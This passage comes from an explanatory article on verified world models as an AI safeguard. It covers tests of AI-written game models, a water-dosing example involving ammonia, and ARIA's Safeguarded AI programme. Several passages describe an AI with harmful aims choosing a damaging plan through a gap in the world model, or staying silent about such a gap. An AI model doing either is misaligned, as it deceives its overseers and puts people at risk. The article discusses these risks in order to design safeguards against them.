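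A larger sample would have caught this omission, because 300 random games would miss the rule less than once in 2,000 attempts. But if a rule decides only one random game in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 games would miss it 82% of the time. Finding the error also wasn't enough to repair it, because the language model never worked out the missing rule from examples in any condition Aguilar Martín tried. Writing the rule into the description worked every time.

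It helps more to choose test games in which the omission is likely to matter. In a second game, designed to have an especially well-hidden error, the faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 with a game played by a trusted planner, the test exposed the error. People who audit a model of the real world rarely have a planner they trust, but they can at least test the model on the plans that the AI proposes instead of on typical situations.

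The experiment doesn't show that every AI-written model has such gaps. When the description was complete and the game was small, Aguilar Martín found practically no difference between the situations in the test and those the planner reached. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect play.

The result also shows a problem with measuring ε. An error rate measured on random games would have been very low. It would have been correct for those games, but it would have greatly understated the error in the games that the planner went on to play. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because planning can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. It adds that a model trained to predict only what a task requires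 may leave out facts that matter for safety. It advises tracing how the model's errors affect decisions and the behaviour of the whole system, which means combining a model audit with a decision review.

### When the AI knows more than its model

The AI that chooses the doses may well have learned about ammonia in training, even if the world model doesn't include it. But the verifier checks each dose only against the written model, so this knowledge doesn't affect the result. Someone who asked the AI whether anything in the river could make the dose unsafe might get a better answer than the proof provides.

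Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. That is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody can read it.

An omission from the world model is more serious if the AI has harmful aims, because several plans may pass the verifier and the AI could choose one that does damage through a pathway the model lacks. Ammann's reply proposes requiring a proof that the approved solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline to answer, so it can't steer events by choosing among solutions. If requiring a unique solution is too strict, the verifier can still limit how much choice the AI has.

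This safeguard is clever because it restricts the deliberate use of omissions without anyone having to find them, but it doesn't protect against accidents. Suppose the water plant requires the lowest dose that passes, rounded up to the nearest 0.1. On a 20-degree day the only correct answer is 2.4, which is unsafe if the water contains ammonia.

People can also ask AI systems to look for gaps in the model before using it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could criticise proposed specifications and generate cases where two of them disagree. An honest and competent AI would probably mention the ammonia, but one that stood to gain from the gap might not, so it would make sense to ask other systems as well.

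### Where the work stands in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple started the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

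The plan has since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its tools for modelling and proof, because general AI was advancing faster than expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the programme then dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, and made cybersecurity its first priority. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

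The existing projects on physical systems will run to completion. The team for one of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply process. Judging by the experiments on fault trees, asking people who know the field is a good way to look for omissions.

The new thesis recognises the problem with audits. It says that as AI systems produce more and larger proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to examine carefully. The programme is funding tools to show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and to monitor systems in use. These aims are sensible, but the thesis doesn't report any measurements of how many omissions such tools find.

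Cybersecurity is a good place to start, because engineers write the software and can often specify what it should do. The thesis cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Fonseca and colleagues found that verified software can still fail where it meets unverified code, so it is encouraging that ARIA's 2026 funding call had a separate track for adversarial evaluation.

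Success there would show that AI can make proofs much easier to produce, but it would be weaker evidence that people can write and audit an adequate model of a power grid or a river. The thesis defers work on energy, transport and medical devices until the tools are more mature. In May 2026, Ammann had not yet decided whether to open another funding call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.
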